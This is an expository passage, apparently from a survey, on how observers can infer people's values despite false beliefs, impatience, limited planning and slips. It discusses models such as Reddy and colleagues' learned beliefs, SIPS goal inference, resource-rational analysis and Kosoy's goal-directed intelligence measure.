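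In *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), the doctoral thesis that developed these models, Evans distinguishes intrinsic preferences from instrumental ones. Wanting noodles is intrinsic, while wanting to go to a particular noodle shop is instrumental and would disappear if the person learned that the shop was closed. The difference matters to anyone trying to help. The person would still want noodles, so a good assistant would suggest another noodle shop instead of a faster route to the closed one.

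Some models that infer people's beliefs don't allow those beliefs to be false. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) defines a joint posterior over a person's goal and the whole history of their beliefs, but then assumes that the person always knows the true state of the world. The observer can infer what the person knows from their actions, but can never conclude that the person was mistaken.

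### Being wrong about how the world works

People can also misjudge what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) keep a common noise model, maximum causal entropy, but calculate each action's value using the transition function the person believes in. Actions that look foolish can then be nearly optimal given that belief. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for the dry road they thought they were on.

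Reddy and colleagues' method can in principle learn a person's mistaken belief and rewards together, but they found that this usually made the belief too hard to learn, so they learn the belief first. People do training tasks whose goals the observer already knows, and the algorithm finds the beliefs that make their actions most probable. It then uses those beliefs to infer what people want in new tasks. The training tasks need different targets, because with only one task, anything a person did would fit the belief that every button leads straight to the target.

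Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user who moved around a grid of 49 squares with wrong beliefs about which way each button would move them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's rewards, but it succeeded once it used the learned beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach. This is a reason for caution about joint inference in general, although it worked for Evans and colleagues on a small map with a handful of unknowns.

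Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The algorithm found that their actions better suited a slower version of the game. It used that version to estimate where each player was trying to go next, and adjusted the controls to take them there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

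The improvement shows that the learned model was useful, but it does not show that the players believed the game was slower than it was. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works and still plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to think through. Someone with slow reactions might also look like someone who expects a slower game. The study did not test whether the method could infer what players value, since everyone was trying to land between the flags.

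### Mistakes that come from forgetting

In *More Than Irrational* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski explain where some false beliefs come from. Their agent stores its observations in a memory that decays, works out its beliefs from what remains using Bayes' rule, and chooses well given those beliefs. Because it recalculates its beliefs from the whole memory at every step, losing one old observation can change its view of everything that has happened since.

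They tested the model in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to the arm that holds the matching object. At each step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. When θ is 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, it looks several times before leaving. Repeated looks help because a single sighting has a 60 percent chance of surviving the next step, while at least one of three has a 94 percent chance. At 0.7, the agent sets off, forgets the object and goes back to check. At 1, it skips the room and guesses which arm is correct.

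Zhu and colleagues estimate θ from behavior using nested particle filtering. The observer keeps a set of candidate values of θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the candidates that made that action probable. The error in the estimate, averaged over five runs for each of eleven true values of θ, fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. A simulated assistant trained with these estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, give more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and tell the most forgetful which way to go.

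These results are good, but the observer already knew the layout of the maze and what the users wanted, and the simulated users forgot in exactly the way the model assumed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. The behavior at 0.7 may be the most useful part for value inference, because someone who keeps returning to a room because they forget what is in it could easily look like someone who enjoys being there.

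### Data that separate impatience from taste

Economists have studied in detail which records of behavior reveal impatience. They usually work with a simpler discount curve than the hyperbolic one. A reward now gets full weight, and a reward t periods away gets a weight of bδᵗ. A value of b below one represents present bias, an extra preference for whatever is immediate. (Economists write β for b, which would clash with the rationality parameter.)

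We can infer less from people putting things off than it seems. Suppose a person has two days to do a task. They do it on the first day 20 percent of the time and, if it is still undone, on the second day 90 percent of the time. Let δ be one, and let the task's net benefit vary from day to day.

| Net benefit on a given day | Probability | Person with b = 1 | Person with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
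| Bad day | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary day | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Good day | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

For the person without present bias, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1, so on the first day they act only if it is a good day. For the present-biased person, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.35, so they do the same. On the second day, both do the task unless it is a bad day, so their behavior is identical on both days.

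Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that this is a general problem. If the chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, any values of b and δ can explain the record of a person who is either sophisticated or fully naive. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), finds no convincing economic reason in most settings for the restrictions on the distribution of benefits that an observer would need to rule out some of these values.

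Even changes of plan don't necessarily show that people are inconsistent. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 percent did when they had a surprise chance to choose again. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that perfectly consistent people could behave this way. Suppose that an unhealthy snack will be better by 1 on 80 percent of days, and a healthy one will be better by 5 on the rest, when the person feels too full for anything heavy. The healthy snack is the better choice in advance, since 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. On the day, the person knows how they feel and switches to the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time. A lunch walker who almost always orders from the café in advance but mostly eats donuts on the street could be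 consistent in the same way. For choices along a single scale, such as how much to eat, Strack and Taubinsky find that reversals count against consistency only when a person who preferred one option in advance always prefers the other later.

Going to extra trouble to give up an option is much stronger evidence of time inconsistency. A time-consistent person gains nothing by losing the chance to decide at the shop door, so they wouldn't walk further to avoid it unless they liked the longer route for some other reason. Strack and Taubinsky confirm that this kind of commitment rules out time consistency, although it doesn't measure how impatient the person is. Not committing shows little, because a naive person sees no need to commit.

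To measure impatience, researchers need something whose value doesn't vary with the person's mood, such as money the person will receive much later. They can ask how much of that money the person would give up for a tasty snack, first a week before eating it and again at the moment of eating. Averaging over many occasions removes the effect of random changes in appetite but not the effect of present bias. If b is 0.5, the person will on average give up twice as much at the moment of eating as a week before.

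Observers can also look for circumstances that change the later effects of an action but not its immediate appeal. An important meeting might make a sluggish afternoon matter more without changing how the donut tastes. If the walker's choice at the shop door hardly changes when there is such a meeting, the walker gives little weight to the afternoon. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that, for people who discount exponentially, each such circumstance narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one.

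*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the approach to sophisticated people with present bias. The method depends on people foreseeing their own bias and doesn't readily extend to naive people, who were also the harder case in the lunch walk example. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) obtains a single value of b for sophisticated people who face a fixed final period.

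### Knowing the bias but not the values

Even if the observer knows exactly how someone discounts, part of what that person values can remain hidden. Skalse and Abate describe a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the results (+30). With k = 1, the whole plan scores −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising scores −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home scores 0. A naive person buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated person never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

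Now suppose that the effort of exercising is worth −1.5 and the results are worth only 1. At the gym, exercising still scores −1.5 + 1/2 = −1, so a sophisticated person behaves as before. But without discounting, exercising is better than going home by 14 in the original case and worse by 0.5 in the new one. An observer who wanted to help this person live by their undiscounted values could not tell from this behavior whether to encourage them to go.

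Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is almost unavoidable in tasks that are certain to end. Unless hyperbolic and exponential discounting agree over the first step, even unlimited data about a hyperbolic discounter is not enough to determine what that person would do if they discounted exponentially. The proof concerns behavior in a single environment, so observing different kinds of choices can still help. If the person could make a binding booking one step ahead, exercise would score −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 in the original case and −1.5/2 + 1/3 = −0.42 in the new one, so only the person in the original case would book.

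These calculations also leave out the possibility that the planner at the start and the eater at the shop door have separate values.

### Every bias has to be on the list

An explicit bias model can correct only for the flaws that someone has put into it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who knows about this tendency can correct for it. An observer who treats the error as random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

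A model with impatience and false beliefs about restaurants would do no better. The planning fallacy is also a false belief, but the model would account for it only if the modeler included the length of the task among the things the student could be wrong about. Otherwise the model would fit the lost sleep as well as it could using the biases it includes, perhaps by estimating that the student didn't care much about sleep.

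Adding more biases also makes values harder to infer, because each one is another possible explanation for the same behavior. Judges in Evans and colleagues' second experiment already explained one short walk by temptation, ignorance of a nearer shop and a liking for a particular branch. Reddy and colleagues' single method covers a wide class of mistakes, but it requires tasks with known goals, and in continuous settings they described the mistaken beliefs with at most seven numbers. Neither impatience nor false belief accurately describes a walker who knows the café is good for the afternoon but doesn't think that far ahead.

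## The explicit-bias view: limited planning

To model a walker who doesn't think as far ahead as the afternoon, researchers give the agent a planning horizon, a number of steps n beyond which it ignores every reward. They call this flaw myopia. The value of action a in state s to an agent that looks n steps ahead is

EUₙ(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EUₙ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that looks best in the next state s′ with one less step of foresight. When n is zero, only the immediate reward U(s, a) counts. At the door of the donut shop, the donut gives +10 now and −10 one step later. The café meal gives −10 after three steps and +20 after four.

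| Horizon at the shop door | Donut | Walking on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Donut |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | Donut |
| 4 or more | 0 | 10 | Café |

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. A walker who looks three steps ahead foresees the dull food but not the good afternoon, so they have more reason to avoid the café than a walker who looks only two steps ahead.

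### Myopia and impatience

The impatient walker in Evans and colleagues' model considers the afternoon but gives it less weight. With k = 1, this walker will pass the shop if the afternoon is worth more than 37.5. A walker who plans only three steps ahead doesn't consider the afternoon, and so would stop for the donut even if the afternoon were worth 4,000. They might change their mind if a friend mentioned the afternoon.

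The two flaws can also change a person's plans in opposite directions. A naive impatient walker sets out for the café but gives in and has a donut at the shop. A walker with a horizon of five steps first plans to have a donut, because they can foresee the dull meal five steps away but not the afternoon six steps away. One step later they can foresee the afternoon too, and they switch to the café.

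Researchers don't always distinguish limited planning from impatience. Ghosal and colleagues simulate what they call myopia by changing how steeply the person discounts later rewards, which models impatience.

Poor foresight can also look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* describes people who are perfectly patient but can only estimate future events by imagining them, with errors. Suppose that the values of events vary around zero with variance v, and that imagining an event t steps away adds an error with variance wt. The best estimate shrinks the imagined value toward zero, multiplying it by

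v/(v + wt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = w/v

This is the hyperbolic discount curve, with α in place of k. On average, a patient walker with α = 1 would value the two lunches exactly as the impatient walker with k = 1 does. Better information about afternoons would reduce w and make the patient walker act more patiently, but it would not have that effect on someone who cares less about the future.

A short planning horizon can make values easier to infer. In a driving example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted driver's behavior varies with how much they care about speed, so a robot that correctly models the driver as short-sighted can infer this preference more easily.

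### Planning on a budget

A model with a fixed planning horizon works badly for long tasks that pay off only at the end. If someone wants a gem that is twenty steps away behind two locked doors, a five-step horizon contains no reward, so the model predicts aimless wandering. People usually head for somewhere that looks promising and plan again when they get there.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) build an agent that works this way. It starts with a goal g and draws a random search budget η, the largest number of situations it will examine before acting. The budget is the number of successes before the r-th failure in a series of trials, where each success means continuing the search and has probability q. With their usual settings of r = 2 and q = 0.95, the budget averages 38.

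The agent searches with a version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each situation s that it could examine next, it adds the cost c(s) of getting there to a rough guess h(s, g) of the remaining distance to the goal. It then picks one with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g))/γ)

Here γ sets how random the search is. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the noise is in the agent's search rather than its actions. When the budget runs out, the agent's plan is the path to the last situation it selected. It follows this plan without replanning until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then searches again with a new budget.

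The rough guess h, called a heuristic, largely determines which mistakes the agent makes. If h measures straight-line distance and ignores locked doors, the agent will tend to walk up to one without the key.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It is a form of particle filtering, like the method Zhu and colleagues use to estimate forgetfulness.

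1. The observer draws many guesses, each consisting of a goal and an empty plan.
2. When the person moves, the observer checks whether the plan in each guess already covers this step. If it doesn't, the observer draws a search budget and runs the planner to extend the plan.
3. The observer gives more weight to guesses whose plans predicted where the person is now.
4. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.
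5. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer copies them and drops the weak ones. The observer also tries out changes, such as a goal close to where the person is now, or a new plan from around the point where the predicted route left the real one.

The observer extends plans only as far as the person has got, and so does not need to solve the whole maze for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a person wants one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one example, after the person picks up a key, SIPS's estimate of which gem they want is still uncertain. When they walk past the door to the red gem, SIPS rules red out. They then use the key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem. This is a mistake because they needed to collect two more keys first, and now they can no longer reach the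 gem. SIPS nevertheless infers that they want the blue gem.

It can do so because someone who wants the blue gem and plans only a little way ahead is likely to make this mistake. Such a person might fail to plan for the remaining door, and so open the first one, 60 percent of the time, while someone who wants the yellow gem might open it by accident 5 percent of the time. Opening the door would then favor blue by 12 to 1. A Boltzmann-rational person who wanted the blue gem would know that opening the door puts it out of reach, and might do so only 1 percent of the time. An observer who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational would therefore take the same action as evidence for yellow, by 5 to 1.

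Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Boltzmann models in four tasks, including one with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states. In the gem puzzle, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than chance and took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 seconds for SIPS. It did badly mainly because the algorithm ran out of iterations before it had computed the values of the states, so the researchers also tested a Boltzmann model that was given in advance the states the person would visit. Halfway through the person's route, SIPS ranked the true goal first more often than this second model in three of the four tasks, but three quarters of the way through, the Boltzmann model did so more often in all four. Modeling limited search therefore made inference much faster and often allowed an earlier guess, but it didn't always make the final answer more accurate, even though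 the non-optimal routes were generated by the planner assumed in SIPS.

The accuracy of SIPS also depends on assuming the right heuristic. In a task where the person stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, SIPS ranked the true goal first 87 percent of the time when the person used the heuristic it assumed, and 43 percent of the time when the person used a cruder one. Accuracy fell partly because the cruder heuristic made behavior more random. When SIPS inferred the goals of five real people, whose heuristics were unknown, it was right 73 percent of the time in this task and 79 percent in the gem puzzle.

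### Mistakes in goals and actions

People also slip while carrying out a good plan, or misremember what they were trying to do. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the planning agent. At each step, the agent has a small chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or of correcting an earlier swap. It also has a small chance of departing from its planned action.

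Participants watched agents make mistakes and judged which goals were most likely, with bonuses for accuracy. The analysis included answers from 18 people for the gem puzzle and 27 for the word puzzle. The full model's inferences correlated closely with the average human judgment (r = 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for words).

In one gem puzzle, the agent wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. People and the full model both inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the wrong door. The Boltzmann model shifted its inference toward the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys. When an agent stacked "paer", people and the full model inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

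The Boltzmann model matched people slightly better than the full model when the only mistakes in the gem puzzle were slips in carrying out a plan. It also matched them closely on short-sighted plans in the word puzzle, probably because the agent could undo these mistakes in one or two moves. A single wrong move looks much the same whether it comes from poor planning or a slip, so the full model's extra detail about planning matters most when a mistake has lasting effects.

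The researchers designed the routes around the kinds of mistakes that the full model includes, which gave that model an advantage. People seem to have inferred goals without fully working out what had gone wrong. When asked afterwards, they noticed 81 percent of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70 percent in the word puzzle. They correctly identified only 20 percent of the action mistakes in the word puzzle.

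### How much computation a person uses

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate from behavior how much computation a person puts into a decision. In their example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find. When that route is just as long but harder to work out, the person goes to the blue star instead. A Boltzmann model can't explain the switch, because the length of the best route to each star hasn't changed. A limit on how far the person can search does explain it, and suggests that a hint at the start of the route would help.

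Let m be the amount of computation (Jacob and colleagues call it β, which here means the rationality parameter). The probability of an action is then

P(a | s) = Σₘ P(m) P(a | s, R, m)

R is the person's reward function, and P(m) describes how often this person, or a group of similar people, uses each budget. The observer fits R and P(m) together. Running the planner from scratch for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 steps ahead produces the answers for every shorter search along the way.

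Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method recovered the agents' planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of their next actions, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. However, the agents followed exactly the model that the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards, so knowing how much the agents planned was not enough to work out what they wanted.

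The other two tasks used records of real people. In one, a game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colors so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret the words. The weakest pairs seemed to use only literal meanings, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. But the budget model identified the speaker's color only about as accurately as the Boltzmann model when the researchers grouped games by skill (84.0 against 83.9 percent), and slightly less accurately when they grouped them by difficulty (82.7 against 83.5 percent).

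In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examined. The inferred budget was larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per move, as expected if it measured thinking. When the researchers grouped players by rating, the inferred budget predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for varying how much the players explored. Because chess players are known to be trying to win, this part of the study could test whether the method recovers limits on planning but not whether it recovers values.

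### Biases as good uses of limited thought

All these models require someone to decide how people plan. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a principle for deciding. People should use the method of thinking that gives the best balance between good decisions and mental effort. In symbols, they should use the heuristic h that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

The result is the decision that h leads to, and the cost is the value of the time and effort the person could have spent on something else. The choice is limited to heuristics that a human brain can carry out. Unlike Ortega and Braun's information cost, this cost applies to individual steps of thought, so the theory can predict which considerations a person skips.

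Suppose that thinking as far ahead as the afternoon raises the utility of lunch by 10 on one walk in five and makes no difference on the others. The average gain is 2, so if the effort of thinking lowers utility by 3, the walker is better off not thinking that far ahead and sometimes having the wrong lunch. This explanation fits a visitor better than someone who walks down the same street every day, because the regular walker has to work it out only once.

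The principle can also explain errors that look less like saving effort. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, discusses why people overestimate the chance of rare disasters such as shark attacks, using the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would need to imagine 38 to be 99.9 percent sure of including the bullet at least once. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes would do better to pick them in proportion to their probability times how good or bad they are. If death is 1,000 times as bad as winning is good, the first outcome this person imagines will be death 99.5 percent of the time, so they will greatly overestimate the risk but decline to play.

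An observer who knew this could infer that a person who refuses to go snorkeling might still love the sea. Griffiths also discusses someone planning a twenty-year career who can see only five years ahead. Such a person does better if they are too optimistic, so their optimism, which looks like a second bias, partly compensates for the short horizon.

Resource rationality is attractive for value inference because the observer no longer needs a separate model for each bias. Ho and Griffiths argue that a theory that derives people's shortcuts from their limits can make predictions in situations nobody has studied. But Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In some experiments on simple visual judgments, people gathered more evidence before deciding than would have maximized their reward. Researchers using the method are also supposed to revise the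 assumed limits when predictions fail, which makes it easy to find limits that fit any given behavior.

Limited thought also doesn't explain every mistake. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them, and Griffiths answered that he wasn't claiming to explain all such behavior. The objection also applies to a walker who knows exactly how the afternoon will go and eats the donut anyway.

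### The planner still has to be specified

Resource-rational analysis brings the explicit-bias view close to bounded agency, because it doesn't need a list of biases either. But the observer still has to specify which mental operations a person can perform and how much effort each one takes. Under the bounded-agency view, the observer considers only how well the person's policy performs, whatever thinking produced it.

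Other recent work also defines limited agents by their results alone. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an agent by two numbers. One is the agent's minimum chance of achieving a goal, relative to an optimal agent's chance. The other is the largest number of subgoals a goal can have for that minimum to apply. One model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that a learner's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks toward zero.

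With a specified planner, an observer can predict that someone will waste a key at a particular door, so an assistant can warn them in time. A minimum success rate doesn't show which goals the person will fail to achieve, or how. But the specified planner may be the wrong one, as the drop from 87 to 43 percent with a different heuristic suggests.

Recent models still rely on researchers' judgment about how people plan. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) uses A* to choose subgoals and a separate simulation-based search to choose movements. One weight in the subgoal formula affects, for example, whether an agent searches nearby first. The researchers set it to 0.05 because that value reliably produced natural-looking behavior. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) returns to Boltzmann noise in actions. Its agents estimate the cost of the best plan from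 where they believe they are, so their mistakes come from false beliefs and noise, not from stopping the search early. The same is true of Zhu and colleagues' forgetful agent.

An observer could try to learn the planner instead of specifying it. *GRAIL* (2026) does this by imitating examples of people or machines pursuing each possible goal, including their habitual detours. In a grid world with six possible goals and only a tenth of the route visible, its versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.31 for an earlier method. But the observer has to know the goal behind each example. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* considers two ways to make the planner learnable. One is to first watch people do tasks where the reward is known, but this can miss errors that appear only in other tasks. The other is to assume that people are close to optimal, which brings back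 much of the assumption that explicit bias models were meant to replace.

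## The bounded-agency view: people as partly competent pursuers of goals

Vanessa Kosoy's theory lets an observer score a candidate goal without knowing how the person plans. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of its world and uses them to make long-term plans to reach its goals. She wants the theory to cover people as well as machines, partly because it could then describe how an AI system should learn values from humans.

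### Goals made to fit the behavior

Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so optimality alone can't distinguish goal-directed behavior from any other kind. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to any history in which the lunch walker makes exactly the choices they do make, and 0 to every other history. By this standard the walker never makes a mistake. A rock is also optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still. Contrived beliefs can have the same effect, since the walker would also be acting optimally if they were certain that any change of routine would end in disaster.

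These explanations copy the policy into the goal or the belief, so describing them takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself. Kosoy's definition subtracts those bits. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there is a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

A history here is a complete sequence of actions and observations. ζ is the agent's initial beliefs, which assign a probability to each way the world might respond to its actions. The agent's expected utility is calculated with these beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. C measures complexity in bits. In the simplest version of the theory, C is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. This is called description complexity, and Kosoy writes it as K.

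ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives more probability to simpler worlds. The term D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's beliefs are from it. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the café opens at noon, and ζ₀ gives each answer a probability of one half. If the walker starts out 90 percent sure that the café is closed, the divergence is

½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

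At 99 percent it is 2.3 bits, and at complete certainty it is infinite. An observer can therefore explain behavior by a false belief, as in the explicit-bias view, but the explanation carries a penalty, and the observer should never choose one that requires a belief no evidence could change.

Suppose the walker's goal takes 120 bits to describe, their beliefs take 30, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 500. The condition then holds for any g up to 350. The contrived goal "do exactly what the walker does" would take about 500 bits by itself, leaving nothing for g. These lengths depend on the programming language, but translating from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters less as g gets larger.

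### Charging for time and memory

Kosoy also gives a bounded version of the definition, in which C includes the cost of computing. She represents a policy as a machine with finite memory whose decisions come from a circuit, and a program writes the circuit. C then combines five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory it needs to do so
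- the time the circuit takes to reach a decision
- the memory the circuit needs

The second and third quantities are like the resources used in training, and the last two are like the resources used in applying what was learned. Each quantity has its own weight, and the times enter as logarithms.

The logarithm puts searching and memorizing on the same scale. For example, a program that opens a safe with a 30-bit combination can either store the combination, which takes 30 bits, or try every possibility. The search program can be very short, but it may need 2³⁰ attempts, or about a billion. The base-2 logarithm of 2³⁰ is 30, so if the logarithm of time has a weight of one, searching counts about as much as storing the combination.

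If only length counts, a program that is extremely good at achieving U can still have a small g, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), Kosoy's overview of the research program that the theory belongs to. A program that pursues U by exhaustive search needs a general search routine, a description of U and a number that sets how long to search. The number can be astronomically large and still have a short description, such as "ten to the power of ten to the power of ten". The whole program could therefore be only slightly longer than the description of U, which would make its g small. Kosoy replied that she was aware of this and expects the version that ignores how much computation a program uses to serve only as a toy model.

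If a policy's complexity includes its computing time, any search it relies on makes it more complex. Solving problems whose solutions are easier to recognize than to find then earns credit under the definition. In chess, for example, checking that a position is checkmate takes very little computation, but finding the moves that lead there takes a great deal. Only a long program or a long search could match the policy of someone who often finds those moves.

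### Weighing candidate goals

To infer what a particular person wants, it helps to fix the person's beliefs and score one candidate utility function at a time. The degree of agency can then be written as

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π by U)

Here π is the person's policy and π′ is a policy drawn at random from a simplicity prior, under which a policy whose shortest program is n bits long has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the person, g is 10 bits. Kosoy points out that her measure, with the goal and beliefs fixed, is essentially the "optimization power" already defined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI. Yudkowsky's measure is higher when a smaller share of the possible outcomes would be at least as good as the one that happened.

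A high g isn't enough to make a goal credible, because the contrived goals also score highly. One of the variants in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* deals with this by averaging 1/Pr over all utility functions and giving simpler ones more weight. If we know the person's beliefs, the contribution of each utility function to that average is roughly

w(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(π′ does at least as well as π by U)

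An observer would use this weight to compare candidate goals. Its logarithm is g(π | U) − K(U), so a more complicated goal outweighs a simpler one only if it increases g by more bits than it adds to the description length K(U).

The weight has the form of Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior and 1/Pr in place of the likelihood, though 1/Pr is not the probability that someone with this goal would behave this way. The weight leads to nearly the same conclusions as a Bayesian model in which every number of bits of competence up to some maximum is equally likely in advance, and simpler policies are more probable among those of similar competence.

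The formula also has no rationality parameter. It depends only on which policies do better than which others, so doubling every utility makes no difference, unlike in the Boltzmann model.

### Twenty decisions

The following example does not come from Kosoy. A person makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, each with one answer that is better for their health. They choose the healthier answer 17 times. The other three times, someone offers them a donut and they take it. Suppose at first that all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of answers are equally probable.

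A pattern does at least as well for health if it has three or fewer unhealthy answers. One pattern has none, 20 have one, 190 have two and 1,140 have three, for a total of 1,351.

| Candidate goal | Patterns that do at least as well | g(π \| U) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,351 | 9.6 bits |
| Health, except donuts | 1 | 20 bits |

The second goal scores 10.4 bits more because the person achieves it perfectly. An observer who uses the weights above will conclude that the person values donuts, unless the words "except donuts" take more than 10.4 bits to describe. If they take 5 bits, the odds are 42 to 1 that the donuts are part of what the person wants. If they take 15 bits, the odds are 24 to 1 that the person wants health and lapsed three times.

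Suppose instead that the three unhealthy choices had nothing in common. To write them into the goal, the observer would have to specify how many exceptions there are, from 0 to 20, and which decisions they affect. Picking out one of these 21 × 1,140 = 23,940 possibilities takes 14.5 bits. The odds are then 18 to 1 that these choices were slips. The observer can reach this sensible answer without a theory of psychology because scattered slips need a long description, unlike a temptation that always involves donuts.

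More decisions make the problem worse. If the person makes 200 decisions and takes 30 donuts, g is about 81 bits for health and 200 bits for health except donuts. Describing the exception would now have to take about 119 bits for the observer to reject it, but "except donuts" is the same length as before. If the donuts are lapses, an observer who weights patterns equally therefore becomes increasingly sure of the wrong answer, just as an observer with a Boltzmann model does.

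Kosoy's theory gives a different result because it weights policies by simplicity. Suppose the health goal takes 8 bits to describe, "except donuts" takes another 5, and the instruction "choose whatever scores higher by this goal" takes 2. "Always choose the healthier option" is then a 10-bit program, and "choose the healthier option, except take donuts" is a 15-bit program. If no shorter programs do as well, the scores are approximately as follows.

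| Candidate goal | g(π \| U) | K(U) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Health, except donuts | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The exception adds 5 bits to the goal and 5 bits to the policies that achieve it, so the two cancel. The observer has no reason to prefer either explanation, even after 200 or 2,000 decisions. That is better than growing confidence in the wrong answer, but the observer still can't tell whether to help this person avoid donuts. Small changes in the assumed lengths would also lead the observer to prefer one explanation, and those lengths depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in word for donuts would shorten the exception.

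The difference of 2 bits is tiny because these decisions are easy. Someone who can tell which of two answers is healthier needs hardly any more skill to pick it. A high degree of agency requires harder problems and a complexity measure that reflects their difficulty.

Random slips are easier to handle if the observer knows the person's whole policy instead of one record of 20 decisions. A policy that slips with probability 0.15 at each decision makes different slips each time, so no fixed list of exceptions would make the policy optimal.

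### The 2023 agency measure

Kosoy's more recent measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI begins with the Solomonoff prior, which considers every program that could be generating AIXI's observations and gives shorter programs more probability. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because the Solomonoff prior is not computable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also points out that AIXI shows what an ideal agent would do with a given utility function, while value inference starts from a non-ideal agent whose utility function is unknown.

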